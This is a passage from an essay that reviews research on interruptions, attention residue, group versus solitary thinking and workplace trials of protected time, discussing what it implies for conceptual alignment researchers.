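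Overnight breaks are the easiest to use, because researchers get them anyway. A team that has spent the afternoon going through examples could reread them the next morning before settling on an interpretation. This delays the decision by a day, but the only extra work is the rereading.

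## What interruptions cost

People usually know when lunch or bedtime is coming and can stop at a sensible point, but a colleague's question may arrive just as a researcher has grasped an idea. The case for protected time depends heavily on how much such interruptions set work back. People interrupted during simple tasks lose a few seconds and sometimes their place. The loss is probably much greater in complicated work, but the evidence for that is thinner.

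### From the alert to the next mistake

Suppose the phone rings while a researcher is checking an argument. The ring is the alert, and the few seconds before the researcher answers are the interruption lag, long enough to finish a sentence or make a note. The call is the other task. The resumption lag runs from the end of the call to the researcher's first action on the argument, even if that action is wrong.

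*Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) measured the resumption lag with a puzzle in which people move coloured discs between three pegs to match a target pattern. Twenty students planned each solution before starting. On some trials, a short questionnaire about their mood replaced the puzzle after the third move. The fourth move took 2.65 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a six-second one and about 6.1 seconds after an eighteen-second one. Students who knew in advance how long the interruption would last resumed no faster.

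Even interruptions of a few seconds can cause errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat seven steps in a fixed order, which they remembered from the letters of the word UNRAVEL. Each step required a different simple judgement, such as whether a character on the screen was red or yellow. After every six steps or so, the students had to type a few characters before continuing. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they went on to the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The students had lost their place but could still concentrate. The extra errors came only on the first step after an interruption, and the students made no more mistakes in the judgements themselves.

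### A model of losing one's place

The most influential explanation comes from Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*. They treat a goal, such as the intention to check the second case of a proof, as an ordinary memory that fades and competes with others. Whichever goal is most active at a given moment directs what the person does. Its activation is

m = ln(n / √T)

where n is how many times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. Altmann and Trafton assume that people can do this about ten times a second when they do nothing else. Someone who rehearses a goal for two seconds therefore has n = 20 and an activation of 2.65. If they then stop thinking about it, activation falls to 0.95 after a minute and reaches zero after 400 seconds. Below zero, they can't retrieve the goal without a reminder.

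Because of the logarithm, activation falls by the same amount (0.35) each time T doubles, whether from ten seconds to twenty or from ten minutes to twenty, so most of the loss happens early. The goal also has to be more active than competing goals, including those the person has already achieved but not yet forgotten.

A reminder works only if the person connected it with the goal before the interruption. A half-written line is a good reminder because the researcher was looking at it when they stopped. The interruption lag, the time between a warning and the interruption itself, is useful because it gives people a chance to make this connection. In an experiment by Trafton and colleagues (2003), people who had eight seconds' warning prepared more for the interruption and resumed faster than people who had none. The group without warning improved with practice, so people can partly adapt to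 abrupt interruptions.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle much like the Tower of London. A researcher working on a conceptual problem may be holding several definitions, a counterexample and a vague suspicion in mind at once. If there are five such items, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being remembered after an interruption, the researcher will remember all five only 59 per cent of the time. The suspicion is probably the easiest to forget, since nothing on the page would remind the researcher of it.

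### Length, difficulty and timing

The model implies that longer interruptions should do more harm, but that the difference should soon become small. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested this with students who were programming a simulated video recorder. The computer repeatedly made them stop and follow a moving target with the mouse for between 3 and 58 seconds. In the second experiment, with data from 11 students, this curve fitted the average lags closely:

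resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189 × ln(length of interruption in seconds)

The lag was about 1.2 seconds after the shortest interruptions and 1.8 seconds after the longest, and it began to level off when interruptions lasted between 13 and 23 seconds. This helps explain why some earlier studies found that length made no difference. One used interruptions of 30 seconds and nearly three minutes, both past the point where the lag levels off, and measured overall performance instead of the lag.

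The same curve, extended far beyond the data, gives a lag of only 2.6 seconds after an hour-long meeting. That seems implausibly short for someone returning to a difficult proof. The students in the experiment had little to reconstruct, because the video recorder's buttons and display showed them roughly where they had got to.

People take longer to resume work after a difficult interruption than after an easy one of similar length. In a second experiment, Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people with either a mood questionnaire or a short logic question. Both took about five seconds, but people took 4.1 seconds to make their next move after the questionnaire and 5.1 seconds after the logic question. Monk and colleagues also found that people resumed more slowly after more demanding tasks. This is probably because people can keep rehearsing their place during an easy task but not during a hard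 one.

People resume work faster after an interruption at a natural breakpoint, such as the end of a subtask, probably because they have less to remember. A colleague with a question is therefore likely to do less harm by waiting until someone has finished a paragraph than by asking halfway through it.

### Faster but more stressed

Losing a few seconds to each interruption doesn't necessarily make people slower overall. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager and answer 12 emails quickly, correctly and politely. Each person did this three times with different emails: once undisturbed, once with questions from a "supervisor" about personnel, and once with questions about other things, such as how many hot dogs to order for the company party. The questions came by phone or instant message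 about every two minutes, and participants had to respond immediately.

| Average result | No interruptions | Questions about personnel | Questions about other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Politeness score | 29.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
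| Time pressure (1 to 20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

Interrupted participants spent about 10 per cent less time on the emails and did no worse on either measure of quality. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. But interrupted participants were also more stressed, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and felt more frustration and effort after only twenty minutes. People who were more open to new experiences finished interrupted work faster. Surprisingly, people with a greater need for structure did too.

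The result is evidence that people can compensate for interruptions, but it is easy to overstate. The times exclude the time spent on the interruptions. Each session had about ten questions, so interrupted participants would have finished sooner overall only if the average question took less than about fifteen seconds. The errors counted were typos and misspelled names, and the politeness score counted stock phrases such as "Dear Mr", so neither measured whether a reply was well thought out. Each email was also a small, separate task, so participants had little to recall after a question.

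The topic of the question made no significant difference to speed. This seems to conflict with *No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), in which office workers welcomed interruptions about the work they were doing and disliked those about anything else. An earlier experiment had found that interruptions were more disruptive when they required similar mental processes to the main task. These findings may be compatible, because a question about a researcher's own proof can give them a useful idea, while a question about someone else's proof could use the same mental abilities without helping. If so, an organisation should worry less about whether an interruption concerns work than about whether it concerns the problem the researcher is working on.

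### Where the 23 minutes come from

In a study that followed 36 office workers for three days and timed their activities to the second, people who resumed interrupted work on the same day did so after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. This figure comes from a Gallup interview with Gloria Mark about the study. *No Task Left Behind*, based on 24 people at one company, gives a similar average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. Articles about distraction often state that people need 23 minutes to regain their concentration after an interruption, and many cite *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, which doesn't contain that figure.

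Both figures measure time away from a task, not concentration. Suppose a colleague asks an analyst for help at 10.00. The analyst helps, answers an email, takes a call and returns to the original task at 10.23. The observers would record 23 minutes, even if the analyst was concentrating again within seconds of returning.

In the 2005 study, other work can account for nearly the whole gap before people returned to an interrupted task. They worked on an average of 2.26 other things first, and a typical stretch of work on one thing lasted 11 minutes and 4 seconds. Multiplying the two gives 25 minutes. The close match is partly luck, because the gaps had a standard deviation of 55 minutes. That much variation also suggests that a few very long absences raised the average and that most people returned sooner.

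The workers did report trouble resuming. One said they often forgot what they had been testing and tested it again. But the figure mainly shows that people who leave a task tend to do other things before coming back. A researcher who had no trouble concentrating could still lose 25 minutes of a protected block by dealing with two more messages after the first.

### Attention residue

Interruptions can also harm the task that follows. The management researcher Sophie Leroy gave the name "attention residue" to thoughts about one task that persist after a person switches to another. In *Task interrupted* (University of Washington, 2018), she compares it to having too many windows open on an old computer.

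*Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009) reports two experiments on switching between tasks. People found it hard to turn their attention away from an unfinished task, and they did worse on the next one. Finishing the first task did not always prevent this. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which people did a word task and then appraised CVs. Those who finished the word task under time pressure appraised the CVs better than both those who did not finish it and those who finished it without time pressure. They were also the most confident that they had completed the word task. Leroy's explanation is that a deadline gives people a sense of closure.

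A deadline that still lies ahead has the opposite effect. In four studies, *Tasks Interrupted* (Leroy and Glomb, 2018) found that people who expected to be rushed when they returned to the first task had more attention residue and did worse on the interrupting task. They processed information less carefully, missed errors and were less likely to choose the best option, according to UW Bothell's *An ongoing study on the success of staying focused* (2024). A "ready-to-resume" plan, in which people briefly thought about how they would return to the first task, reduced the residue and prevented the drop in performance.

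Leroy's follow-up, *The effect of regulatory focus on attention residue and performance* (2016), reports three further studies of how the framing of each task affects the switch. It extends the theory but does not replicate the original experiments, and there seems to be no large independent replication. The two later papers report support for their predictions across seven studies. Even if every prediction were correct and each study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, all seven would succeed only 21 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of selective reporting, but it is a reason to expect the true effects to be smaller than the published ones.

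In 1927 the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones, and many later writers treated this "Zeigarnik effect" as established. Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, pooled the available studies and found no such advantage. They did find that people tend to go back to interrupted tasks when they get the chance, even without a reward. This tendency is compatible with attention residue, but it doesn't show that unfinished work impairs whatever people do next.

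If attention residue is real, it matters most at the start of a protected block. A researcher who leaves a half-finished grant budget at 8.55, due that afternoon, may spend part of the morning thinking about it even if nobody interrupts. Writing down the next step on the budget takes a minute or two, so it is worth trying even if the benefit is much smaller than reported.

### Essays, code and decisions

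The best evidence on harder work comes from an experiment that Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues published in 2014. Fifty-four students each outlined and wrote three essays. The experimenters interrupted them while they outlined one essay, while they wrote another, and not at all during the third. Graders gave lower marks to both interrupted essays. Interruptions during writing also made the essays shorter, but interruptions during outlining did not, which suggests that the interruptions harmed the students' thinking and did not merely take away time for typing.

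This only appears to conflict with the email experiment. People can answer an email even if they have forgotten the previous one, but an essay has to be coherent, so a writer who forgets part of the plan produces a worse one. Conceptual alignment work is more like writing the essay. Still, a timed student essay takes less than an hour, and nobody has run a similar experiment on a problem that takes weeks.

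Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber studied longer work, analysing about 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmers started editing code within a minute of returning to work in only about a tenth of the sessions. Most first looked through other parts of the program, apparently to rebuild their understanding of it. This delay is far longer than the one or two seconds in Monk and colleagues' experiments. But the recordings don't show how much of this reading the programmers would have done anyway, so they don't measure how much delay an interruption causes.

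Online workers also seem to lose time when they switch tasks. Sandy Gould and colleagues found that people doing a data-entry task at home or in cafés switched to something else about every five minutes, usually for around half a minute. Those who switched more often were slower, even excluding the time they spent away. But the researchers did not control how often people switched, and people who find a task slow or boring may switch more often for that reason.

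A less visible effect of interruptions is that people may resume with only part of what they knew. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports results consistent with people remembering some of the information they saw before an interruption and combining it with what they saw afterwards. A researcher weighing six objections to a safety proposal could return remembering only four and reach a conclusion without noticing that two were missing. An observer would see no delay or obvious error, so the usual measures would not detect this.

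### How often a block survives

If interruptions arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that a block of t hours passes without one is

P(no interruption) = e^(−λt)

A 90-minute block has a 22 per cent chance of passing without interruption if interruptions come once an hour, and a 69 per cent chance if they come once every four hours. For a 90 per cent chance, they would have to come about once every 14 hours. *No Task Left Behind* found that stretches of work averaged about 11 minutes and that interruptions ended 57 per cent of them, or roughly one interruption for every 19 minutes of work. At that rate, about one 90-minute block in a hundred would pass without interruption.

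Many of those interruptions came from the workers themselves. Mark and colleagues found that analysts and developers interrupted themselves about as often as other people or devices interrupted them. For managers, self-interruptions made up 41 per cent of the total. Mark told Gallup about once closing the office door to work on a paper for three free hours, then spending the whole time on small tasks that had piled up.

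Stopping colleagues from interrupting solves only part of the problem, because researchers also interrupt themselves. If colleagues interrupt a researcher once an hour on average, and the researcher also breaks off once an hour, a 90-minute block has a 5 per cent chance of passing without interruption. Stopping every interruption from colleagues raises that chance only to 22 per cent. The gain could be even smaller, because some people check their email more often after they turn off notifications.

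Real interruptions are not completely random. Mark and colleagues found that people who sat near their teammates listened for a pause before interrupting, and Mark told Gallup that several interruptions then tended to arrive in quick succession. This clustering leaves more blocks of time uninterrupted than if the same number of interruptions arrived independently. If interruptions average one an hour but come in bursts of three, a burst arrives every three hours on average, and a 90-minute block has a 61 per cent chance of being uninterrupted.

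A block with one interruption still has value. At one interruption an hour, a 90-minute block contains 1.5 on average. If each takes two minutes and the researcher needs five seconds to resume, the total loss is about three minutes. If the researcher needs fifteen minutes to rebuild the problem, the loss is over 25 minutes, more than a quarter of the block. The value of protection therefore depends mainly on how long it takes to resume, which experimenters have measured precisely for puzzles but hardly at all for research.

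### Chosen and imposed breaks

In interruption experiments, a few seconds away from a task can do harm, while in incubation experiments, several minutes away can help. These results conflict partly because interruption studies mostly measure speed and errors right after the interruption, while incubation studies measure whether people eventually solve the problem. Someone could take three seconds longer to resume and still be more likely to find the answer.

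Forgetting can also explain both results. Altmann and Trafton point out that it is useful for goals to fade, because people would otherwise pursue them for too long. When a researcher is stuck, the thought that fades is probably a wrong approach, but in the middle of a promising argument it is probably something they need. A ten-minute walk could therefore help a researcher who is stuck but harm the work of one who is making progress.

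If so, breaks should work better when people choose when to take them. In 2008, Flora Beeftink and colleagues found that people solved more insight problems when they could take breaks whenever they wanted than when experimenters interrupted them at set times. This fits the explanation, although choosing a break may also help by giving people a feeling of control.

Other evidence suggests that being made to switch tasks can help creative work. In 2017 Jackson Lu, Modupe Akinola and Malia Mason reported that people who had to alternate between two creative tasks at set intervals did better than people who switched whenever they liked or only once, halfway through. Lu and colleagues argue that people don't switch often enough by choice because they don't realise they are stuck on one line of thought.

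The two studies disagree about who should choose the moment, but the second is weak evidence about large problems. Returning to a short creative task requires recalling very little, so even a badly timed switch does little harm. It can do much more harm to a researcher who has spent an hour assembling an argument. But researchers may be just as bad at noticing that they are stuck, and perhaps worse, since nobody tells them that an answer exists. A sensible compromise is to let researchers choose their breaks but have them ask themselves every half hour or so whether they have had a new idea since the last check. Nobody has tested this, and the question is itself a small interruption, though researchers can finish a thought before answering it.

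Some interruptions will still come mid-thought. When one does, the researcher can take ten seconds to write down the next step and any half-formed suspicion. The note serves as the reminder that Altmann and Trafton's model requires and as a rough version of Leroy and Glomb's ready-to-resume plan.

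## Thinking alone and thinking in groups

If solitude helps only by preventing interruptions, an organisation could protect either a morning alone or a morning at a shared whiteboard, and let researchers choose. Experiments suggest that people who think separately first and then compare results do better than people who talk throughout. But much of this advantage seems to come from not having to wait for others, and people who never compare results also lose something.

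### Four people talking and four people apart

In the 1950s the advertising executive Alex Osborn promoted brainstorming, in which a group suggests as many ideas as possible and criticises none of them. He claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this fairly, psychologists compare a group of four with four people who work alone for the same time. They pool the four separate lists and count duplicate ideas only once.

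*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments comparing people who brainstormed together with people who worked apart. People working apart produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference all used pairs. In the paper's own first experiment, 48 German school students had 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Groups of four who talked produced 28 different ideas on average, while four students working apart produced about 75. The students working apart also had more good ideas, 9.5 against 2.5. An idea counted as good if it got the top mark for originality or feasibility and at least the second-highest mark for the other. The average quality of the ideas hardly differed.

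### Why talking groups lose ideas

Members of a group may make less effort because nobody will know who contributed what, which psychologists call free riding. To test this, Diehl and Stroebe told half the students that they would be assessed individually and the other half that only the pooled total counted. Individual assessment helped a little, but groups that talked together and expected individual assessment produced only 32 ideas. Students who worked apart and expected only a pooled total produced 65, even though they could free ride.

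People may also keep quiet because they fear judgement. In the second experiment, 36 psychology students each brainstormed alone. Those who believed that judges were listening behind a mirror, or that other students would watch a recording, averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for those who expected no audience. A third experiment found no clear sign that this fear explains the gap between talking groups and people working apart. The second experiment may matter more for how organisations treat solitary work. It gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's worry about having to justify one's curiosity, because a researcher who has to present the results of every protected morning still has an audience.

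The remaining explanation is that only one person can speak at a time. In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member of their group of four was talking. Some had to stay silent until the lights went off, and others could ignore them.

| Arrangement | Had to wait for others | Could hear others | Different ideas per four people |
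|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms with an intercom | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms without an intercom | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 102.7 |
| Ordinary solitary work | No | No | 106.0 |

Waiting accounts for almost the whole difference. People who sat alone and heard nobody still had fewer than half as many ideas if they had to wait for a light to go off before speaking. Each arrangement had only three groups of four, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Groups in one room talked for only 73 per cent of the time, so they had not run out of time to speak. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that having to hold on to an idea stops people from developing the next one. If so, a talking colleague disrupts thinking in much the same way as a ringing phone, and solitude helps mainly by letting people follow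 a thought as soon as they have it.

A later meta-analysis confirmed that talking groups produce fewer and worse ideas than people working separately, and found larger losses in larger groups. It attributed the losses more to social causes, such as fear of judgement, than to waiting to speak. That conclusion is less convincing than Diehl and Stroebe's because they varied the waiting directly, while the meta-analysis compared experiments that differed in many ways. The meta-analysis also found a larger gap when the people working separately were alone than when they sat in the same room. This is the best hint that solitude itself helps, though it also depends on comparing different experiments.

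### More ideas and better answers

These experiments mostly count suggestions made within 15 minutes. A researcher who wants to know why a safety proposal fails needs one correct explanation, and a list of 75 may be no more useful than a list of 28 if nobody can tell which items are right. In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) point out that the case for working apart had come entirely from studies of generating ideas, not of choosing among them. People also seem to be poor at choosing. According to *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of this research, they prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

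The same review describes evidence that other people's ideas can stimulate new ones, which might help once nobody has to wait to speak. Short silences may provide some of this benefit. RSM Insight (2014), a publication of the Rotterdam School of Management, reports that groups that briefly paused their debate generated 53 per cent more ideas, in 47 per cent more categories. A team could try this in its next meeting.

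Pooling separate lists also works best if people have thought independently, and sitting in separate rooms doesn't guarantee that. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* compared uses for everyday objects suggested by people with and without access to Google. When the researchers pooled the answers into imaginary groups, the larger groups without Google had more distinct ideas than those with it. Researchers who consult the same AI model while working alone might lose variety in the same way, although the study didn't test this.

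### Constant, intermittent and no contact

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, used a task closer to solving a problem. Each person saw a map of 25 cities and looked for the shortest route through all of them and back to the start. People can't reach the best route by making one small improvement after another, because they often have to make a good route worse before they can make it better. Participants had 17 attempts at each map, each lasting up to 50 seconds, and saw the length of their route after every attempt.

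People worked in anonymous groups of three. In some groups they saw each other's latest routes before every new attempt, in others only before every third attempt, and in the rest never.

| Average result | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group, out of 51 attempts | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
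| Attempts that came close while nobody had yet found it | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance of improving on a close attempt | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Groups in constant contact had better routes on average than groups with no contact, but found the shortest route less often. People with poor routes copied better ones, which improved the average, but the groups settled on a shared answer too early. Without contact, the average route exceeded the shortest by roughly 40 per cent more than it did with intermittent contact. Groups with intermittent contact did as well on average as those in constant contact, and found the shortest route about as often as those with none.

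The last two rows of the table help to explain this. Multiplying them gives the share of all attempts in which someone was close to the answer and then got closer: 0.54 per cent with constant contact, 0.94 per cent with intermittent contact and 0.57 per cent with none. People in constant contact were often close but rarely moved, while people without contact kept exploring but were seldom close. With intermittent contact, the routes in a group became more different during the two attempts people made alone, and everyone then had something new to borrow when they next saw each other's routes. Even the person with the best route gained, because a worse route could contain a good stretch that the best one lacked.

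The evidence that intermittent contact works better than constant contact is only moderately strong. After adjusting for the map, practice and ability, the odds of finding the shortest route under constant contact were 0.41 times those under intermittent contact, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.92. The difference between intermittent contact and no contact could easily be due to chance, so this study gives an organisation interested only in its best result no clear reason to prefer one to the other.

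If three people working apart have equal and independent chances of finding the right answer, a 44 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeds means about 18 per cent for each. The group benefits from the higher chance only if someone compares the three answers and recognises the right one. That is easy when the answers are routes whose lengths can be compared, but much harder when three researchers return with different accounts of what honesty means for an AI system.

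A more serious doubt comes from a variation of the experiment in which people could reload their own best route with one click. Groups found the shortest route in 39.1 per cent of trials with constant contact, 39.3 per cent with intermittent contact and 38.1 per cent with none. The advantage of intermittent contact disappeared because people made small changes to the stored route instead of exploring. Researchers nearly always have their best attempt to hand in their notes. Notes are worth keeping because they help people resume after an interruption, but a researcher could sometimes start the morning with a blank page and open the notes an hour later, though nobody seems to have tested this.

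### How far the result carries over

There seems to be no direct replication. In 2020, *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* still listed alternating phases of independent and influenced search as a subject for future research. Findings from related studies conflict on how closely connected a group should be. *Copy or collaborate?* contrasts a simulation in which faster communication lowered long-run performance with an experiment in which better-connected groups did better.

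How much contact helps a group may depend on whom its members copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which well-connected groups did better than loosely connected ones when members adopted the most common solution, but worse when members copied the best performer. A small field where newcomers defer to a few respected researchers looks more like the second case, which favours looser contact. But those researchers are chosen by reputation rather than measured performance, so newcomers may not be copying the best performer.

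What people share may also matter. In *Network Structure and Performance in Information and Solution Spaces*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) found that the same pattern of contact can increase the variety of information people gather while reducing the variety of interpretations they explore. A team could therefore circulate papers and experimental results freely, but ask people to write down their own interpretation before they hear anyone else's.

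Sharing work may also help more in the routing task than in research. People could copy the promising part of a route even if the rest was useless, according to Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*. Parts of a conceptual argument are harder to reuse in another argument, especially if Soares is right that original thinkers start in different directions. The separations lasted less than two minutes, so the experiment can't show whether researchers should compare notes every day or every month.

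### Left alone with nothing but one's thoughts

Solitude is of little use to people who can't bear it, and a famous set of experiments seems to show that many can't. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. According to *Just think* (2014), they typically did not enjoy it, and many preferred to give themselves electric shocks. Of the 42 students in the shock study who had felt the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid another, 18 shocked themselves at least once during 15 minutes alone.

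Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, re-examined the original data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. People rated their enjoyment an average of 5.2 on a nine-point scale whose midpoint meant "somewhat enjoyable". Most of the 42 students never shocked themselves, and 14 of the 18 who did gave curiosity as a reason. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that people's behaviour was more informative than the wording of a scale. Between 32 and 54 per cent of participants, depending on the study, admitted breaking the rules, such as by using their phones.

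Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested with 254 people whether curiosity or a wish to escape from thinking leads people to shock themselves. Someone who only wants to escape should choose the mildest distraction available. But many people gave themselves strong shocks even when they could press a button that produced a mild shock or none, and help with thinking pleasant thoughts did not stop them. This fits curiosity better than escape. Boredom probably played a part too, since more bored people took more shocks in the first of the four experiments (a correlation of 0.31).

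People also enjoy thinking more than they expect to. Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking about thinking*, asked students to predict how enjoyable and engaging it would be to sit in an empty room for 20 minutes. On a seven-point scale, Japanese students predicted 2.7 and afterwards reported 3.3. British students predicted 3.4 and reported 4.7. The experience was still only moderately pleasant, and longer waits were less so. In one experiment, students rated their enjoyment at 4.2 after three minutes alone and 2.9 after twenty.

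None of these people had a problem to solve, a pen or a reason to care about the outcome, so the experiments provide little evidence about researchers' protected thinking time. *Psychological and physiological effects of applying self-control to the mobile phone* describes studies in which people enjoyed thinking more, and their minds wandered less, when they had a particular pleasant event to think about. Researchers also have a topic to think about, though it isn't always pleasant. Someone who dreads the first solitary block should probably try a few before deciding that solitary thinking doesn't suit them.

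### What solitude costs

Of the drawbacks of thinking alone, drift has the best experimental evidence. Drift occurs when someone continues with a poor approach because nobody shows them a better one. For example, the isolated groups in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment found poor routes on average. In *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas*, people chose repeatedly among options whose quality they had to discover. Over 100 rounds, those who could see the choices of four others averaged 397 points, compared with 322 for those working alone. Other people's choices carried useful information about quality in both experiments, but colleagues who share a mistaken assumption could make drift worse.

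Undetected errors are probably the more serious danger in conceptual work, which has no score to reveal them, but there is less evidence about them. The paired discussions in Baig and colleagues' study exposed some misreadings. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors people miss in a month of thinking alone, or how many a colleague would catch.

Participants in the experiments on being left alone showed little sign of rumination. Fox and colleagues report that none of the 18 students who shocked themselves described negative thoughts, and most had been thinking about things like friends and holidays. That is mildly reassuring about short periods, but 15 minutes of daydreaming is very different from months spent stuck on a problem that seems urgent. The experiments were also far too short to measure loneliness. Loneliness seems a small risk for someone who spends three hours alone and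 then has lunch with colleagues, and a larger one for someone who works alone on a grant for a year.

### Seven years on one proof

The mathematician Andrew Wiles is a favourite example of solitary thought, but he did not work in complete isolation. In 1986 he began working in near secrecy on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1991, when his approach had stalled, he went to a conference, where his former supervisor John Coates told him about a newer method. Early in 1993 Wiles explained the argument to a colleague, Nick Katz, and in June he announced a proof.

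That summer, while checking the manuscript for publication, Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. Wiles tried to repair it alone for months, then brought in a former student, Richard Taylor. In September 1994, while re-examining why the repair had failed, Wiles saw that it would work if combined with the approach he had abandoned in 1991. The finished proof appeared as two papers, one written with Taylor.

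Wiles developed most of the argument and the final idea while working alone. Other people gave him a method, exposed an error he had missed during seven years of solitary work, and helped him keep going.

Famous cases like this are a biased sample, because people become famous by succeeding. Suppose 500 mathematicians each spend seven years alone on a great problem and five solve it, while another 500 collaborate and 20 solve it. Biographers would write about the five who succeeded alone and ignore the 495 who failed. Secret attempts that fail are especially easy to overlook, since few people know about them. A fairer sample would include everyone who received a long fellowship to work alone, tracked from the day they received it, even if they later gave up.

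## Trials of protected time in workplaces and science

Employers have tried several policies that the laboratory experiments seem to support, including quiet mornings, weeks without meetings, calendar software and warning lights on desks. These trials are more realistic than ten-minute puzzles because they involve real projects and colleagues who may ignore the rules. However, most lacked a good comparison group, and hardly any measured whether people's work improved.

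### Feeling productive, producing more and having better ideas

Protected time could make people feel more productive, produce more or have better ideas, and any of these can happen without the others. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, Microsoft's developers completed over 20 per cent more pull requests (program changes that colleagues review before accepting), yet 78 per cent of developers said they felt burned out. One organisation also gave all its developers two unplanned days off that year. They made up the lost pull requests within 14 days, but the relief from burnout lasted 14 weeks, a benefit that measuring output alone would have missed.

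Better ideas are the hardest benefit of protected time to measure because they are rare. Suppose a conceptual researcher has one important idea a year on average, at random times, and protected time raises the average to 1.2. A trial would have to follow about 430 researchers in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level. Few organisations employ that many people to do conceptual work, which may be why most trials count something easier or ask people how they feel.

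### Quiet mornings at a printer company

Perlow (1999), in *The Time Famine*, studied a 17-person software group at a large American corporation. The group had nine months to help develop a colour laser printer, although the company's products usually took three to five years. One engineer's log for a day shows that he was at work for twelve and a quarter hours and spent 46 per cent of that time interacting with other people. Before 4:50 p.m., his longest stretch of work on his own tasks was 25 minutes. Engineers often came in early or stayed late to find quiet, but so many did this that they interrupted each other then too.

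Perlow and the engineers then agreed on quiet hours when nobody was supposed to interrupt anyone else. After each phase, group members compared their productivity with what it had been before the trial.

| Period | Quiet hours | Rated their productivity above average |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | Before noon, three days a week | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Second phase | Before 11 am and after 3 pm, five days a week | 7 of 17 (41%) |
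| Third phase | Before noon, three days a week | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| A month after the trial | Blocks that the engineers kept by choice | 8 of 17 (47%) |

In a nine-to-five day, the second phase provided 20 quiet hours a week and the other two provided nine each, yet fewer people felt productive in the second phase. Some engineers thought there was almost too much quiet time, so people took it less seriously, and others disliked having the day split into awkward pieces. This fits Graham's argument for long blocks, but the number of people who felt productive differed by only three or four between phases. Perlow also presented the second phase as a time for interaction, which may have changed how people behaved.

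The engineers needed practice with quiet hours. During the first phase, they often discovered in the middle of a quiet morning that they couldn't continue without a colleague's help. By the third phase, they were better at asking for that help beforehand. A trial of only a week or two would therefore probably underestimate the benefit of quiet hours.

The study had no control group, and Perlow was on site about four days a week, so people may have felt more productive partly because someone was taking an interest in their work. The division's vice president credited quiet time with getting the printer launched on time, which the division had done only once before. That is encouraging, but a single launch could have been on time for many reasons.

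Little of the effect remained nine months after the third phase. When the next product fell behind schedule, managers reintroduced quiet time, but engineers told Perlow that nobody observed it because they had no incentive to. Perlow blames the company's habit of rewarding people who heroically solved crises, which encouraged engineers to interrupt anyone they needed. But two years later, managers were still checking on the engineers less often than before the trial.

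The engineers considered 96 per cent of their interactions helpful, even though many disrupted their work. An organisation that simply reduced contact would therefore lose a lot of help. The better argument for quiet hours is that people can move most questions to the afternoon if they can predict in the morning what they will need.

### Weeks without meetings

Some companies cancel meetings on certain days but let people contact each other as usual. Ben Laker and colleagues surveyed companies with meeting-free days in 2022. Ferguson and Massimi point out in *Circle Back Next Week* (2024) that the few existing investigations barely describe how workers spend the time. A survey of companies that chose the policy also can't show what would have happened without it, since a company that cancels meetings may be changing other things too.

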